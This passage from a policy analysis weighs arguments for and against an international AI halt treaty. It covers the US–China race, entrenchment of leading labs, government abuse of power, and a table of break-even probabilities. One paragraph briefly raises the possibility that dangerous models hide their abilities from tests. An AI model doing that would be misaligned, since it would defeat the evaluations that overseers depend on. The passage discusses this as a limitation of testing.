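*Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that in June Sacks put the American lead over China at six to nine months and warned that the country could lose it through overregulation. The same complaint about Amodei's plan appears in the headline of Leavy (2026), *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. When asked in September whether the industry should slow down, Trump replied that the United States was "leading China in AI" and should stay ahead.

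This is a strong argument against the United States stopping alone, since it would lose its whole lead over China in seven or eight months. It is a much weaker argument against a treaty that binds both countries, where the question is whether China could cheat undetected.

A second reply is that the lead does not depend mainly on those few months. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, argues that the real American advantage is about nine times as much AI compute, which China would need years to match. The United States could therefore keep its lead while running frontier research below full speed, as long as it continued to deploy AI. Amodei makes the related point that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. Both arguments concern a slowdown and apply only partly to a halt. A few months' halt would probably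 leave most of the ninefold advantage in place, but a ten-year halt would give China time to build its own chip industry.

Chinese commentators dispute that anyone can win such a race. In *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Chen (2026) quotes experts who say that no winner can escape the risks of AI. Scher, on the other side of the debate, says much the same. Nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage, but a superintelligence that nobody controls would destroy its makers along with everyone else. If both governments believed this, neither would expect to gain by cheating. However, the Global Times is not a neutral source, and a government that trails in a race has an interest in calling it pointless.

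#### The leaders would lock in their position

Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, a comment for Chatham House, wants governments to take Anthropic's warning seriously without using it as an excuse to entrench American laboratories or escalate the rivalry with Beijing. Some Chinese developers also worry about entrenchment. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, who fears that a few companies will keep the most advanced AI for themselves. Liu wants frontier AI to be open and cheap, and does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make it so.

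How far a halt would entrench the leading companies depends on its wording. If it covers only training at or beyond the most capable level reached so far, companies further back can keep training up to that level, which would shrink the leaders' advantage. A fixed compute limit set well below today's frontier would entrench the leaders, because they would keep models that nobody else was allowed to train. PauseAI's limit and MIRI's would both have this effect unless states also withdrew the existing models.

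The rules that apply before an alarm could favour large companies too. A developer worth a trillion dollars can easily pay for safety cases and resident examiners, but a new competitor might not be able to. A high compute threshold would exempt most small developers, though not one about to catch up with the large ones. No wording would satisfy Liu completely. Nobody can recall a model after its weights are public, so a treaty that must be able to stop dangerous models could hardly let companies publish them freely.

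Sacks's charge of a cartel applies more to the companies' own plans than to a treaty. If rival companies meet to set a common speed, they have an interest in choosing one that suits them all. Under a treaty, public bodies would decide, and states without a frontier company would have a say.

#### Governments would abuse the power

A government that can stop training might use that power against a company it dislikes, but this risk exists even without a treaty. In June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two models offline, according to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026). Officials did this without an agreed trigger or an international finding, both of which a treaty could require.

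An opponent could answer that the June order did not restrict training, and that a treaty would add a new power to the existing one. That is true if the halting law is badly written. Congress could limit the new power to cases where the institutes had made their finding, but it would also have to restrict the export controls and emergency laws that officials already use, since the treaty would not restrict them.

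#### Treaties do not work

Barten's hosts objected that nuclear weapons have spread despite treaties and universal fear of them, and that AI is easier to hide. He replied that a world with treaties is still much better than one without, and that in 1945 he would have expected a nuclear war within seventy years. One host thought "miracle" was the right word for the absence of such a war, given at least six or seven near misses. We can't tell from the record how much was due to treaties and how much to luck. But the claim that treaties often fail isn't enough to reject this one, because in the main example the conditional treaty is worth having even if it succeeds one time in ten.

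### What the example leaves out

In the main example, the break-even point between a conditional treaty and a halt now is 0.36. Modest changes to the example give very different break-even points, even with the probability of danger fixed at 0.2.

| Change to the example | *q* must exceed |
|---|---|
| None | 0.36 |
| Half of the failures are late alarms, which still cost a full halt | 0.42 |
| Preparing for the alarm costs 2 units | 0.48 |
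| False alarms have a probability of 0.57, and each brings a full halt | 0.70 |
| A halt now works only nine times in ten | 0.25 |
| A halt now costs 18, because it starts earlier and lasts longer | 0.19 |
| Preventing the disaster is worth 1,000 | 0.95 |

The 0.57 figure is the earlier estimate for ten assessments in which any two of five institutes can raise the alarm. It counts too heavily against the conditional treaty if most false alarms bring only a three-week pause, as they would under a two-stage procedure.

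In the last row, which may matter most, preventing the disaster is worth 1,000 units, and a halt now is worthwhile once the danger exceeds 1.5%. People who have human extinction in mind will want to use such a number, or a much larger one. Sceptics object that with a large enough number, any remote possibility would justify stopping anything. The size of the loss is therefore a third source of disagreement, besides the two probabilities, and no test result will resolve it.

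The example also treats *q* as separate from the probability of danger, which makes *q* easy to overestimate. But *q* is the chance of success if the danger is real, and in that case models may be good at hiding their abilities or may improve suddenly. Either would make the alarm less likely to work. Researchers who measure how often today's tests catch today's models are mostly measuring an easier case.

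A halt may also only postpone the disaster. The gain of 100 depends on researchers using the time to make AI safe, or on states keeping the halt going until they do. A later halt gives researchers stronger models to study, which was Amodei's objection to a pause in 2023, but probably less time before somebody breaks the halt.

States can revise their choice later. A government could sign a conditional treaty, build the register and train the inspectors, and then press for an immediate halt if its estimate of the danger rose from 10% to 50%. It could then stop much faster than a government with no treaty, which could also change its mind but would have to start by drafting one.

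The example assumes that states have already adopted each treaty. With the danger at 50% and *q* at 0.5, a halt now is worth 35 and a conditional treaty about 20. Someone deciding which one to campaign for should choose the conditional treaty if states are more than 1.7 times as likely to adopt it as they are to adopt a halt now.

There is little evidence about that ratio. PauseAI cites American polls in which 64% to 69% support a pause. But when the Observatory asked people to name the three most likely causes of human extinction, only 18% mentioned AI in its latest survey before the interview, up from 7% in the first. Politicians have told Barten that they would like to regulate AI but could not persuade their voters to accept it. According to ABC News, Amodei considers a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses the most feasible agreement with authoritarian states, tests before release harder,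 and a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still. Either kind of halt would presumably be harder than all of these.
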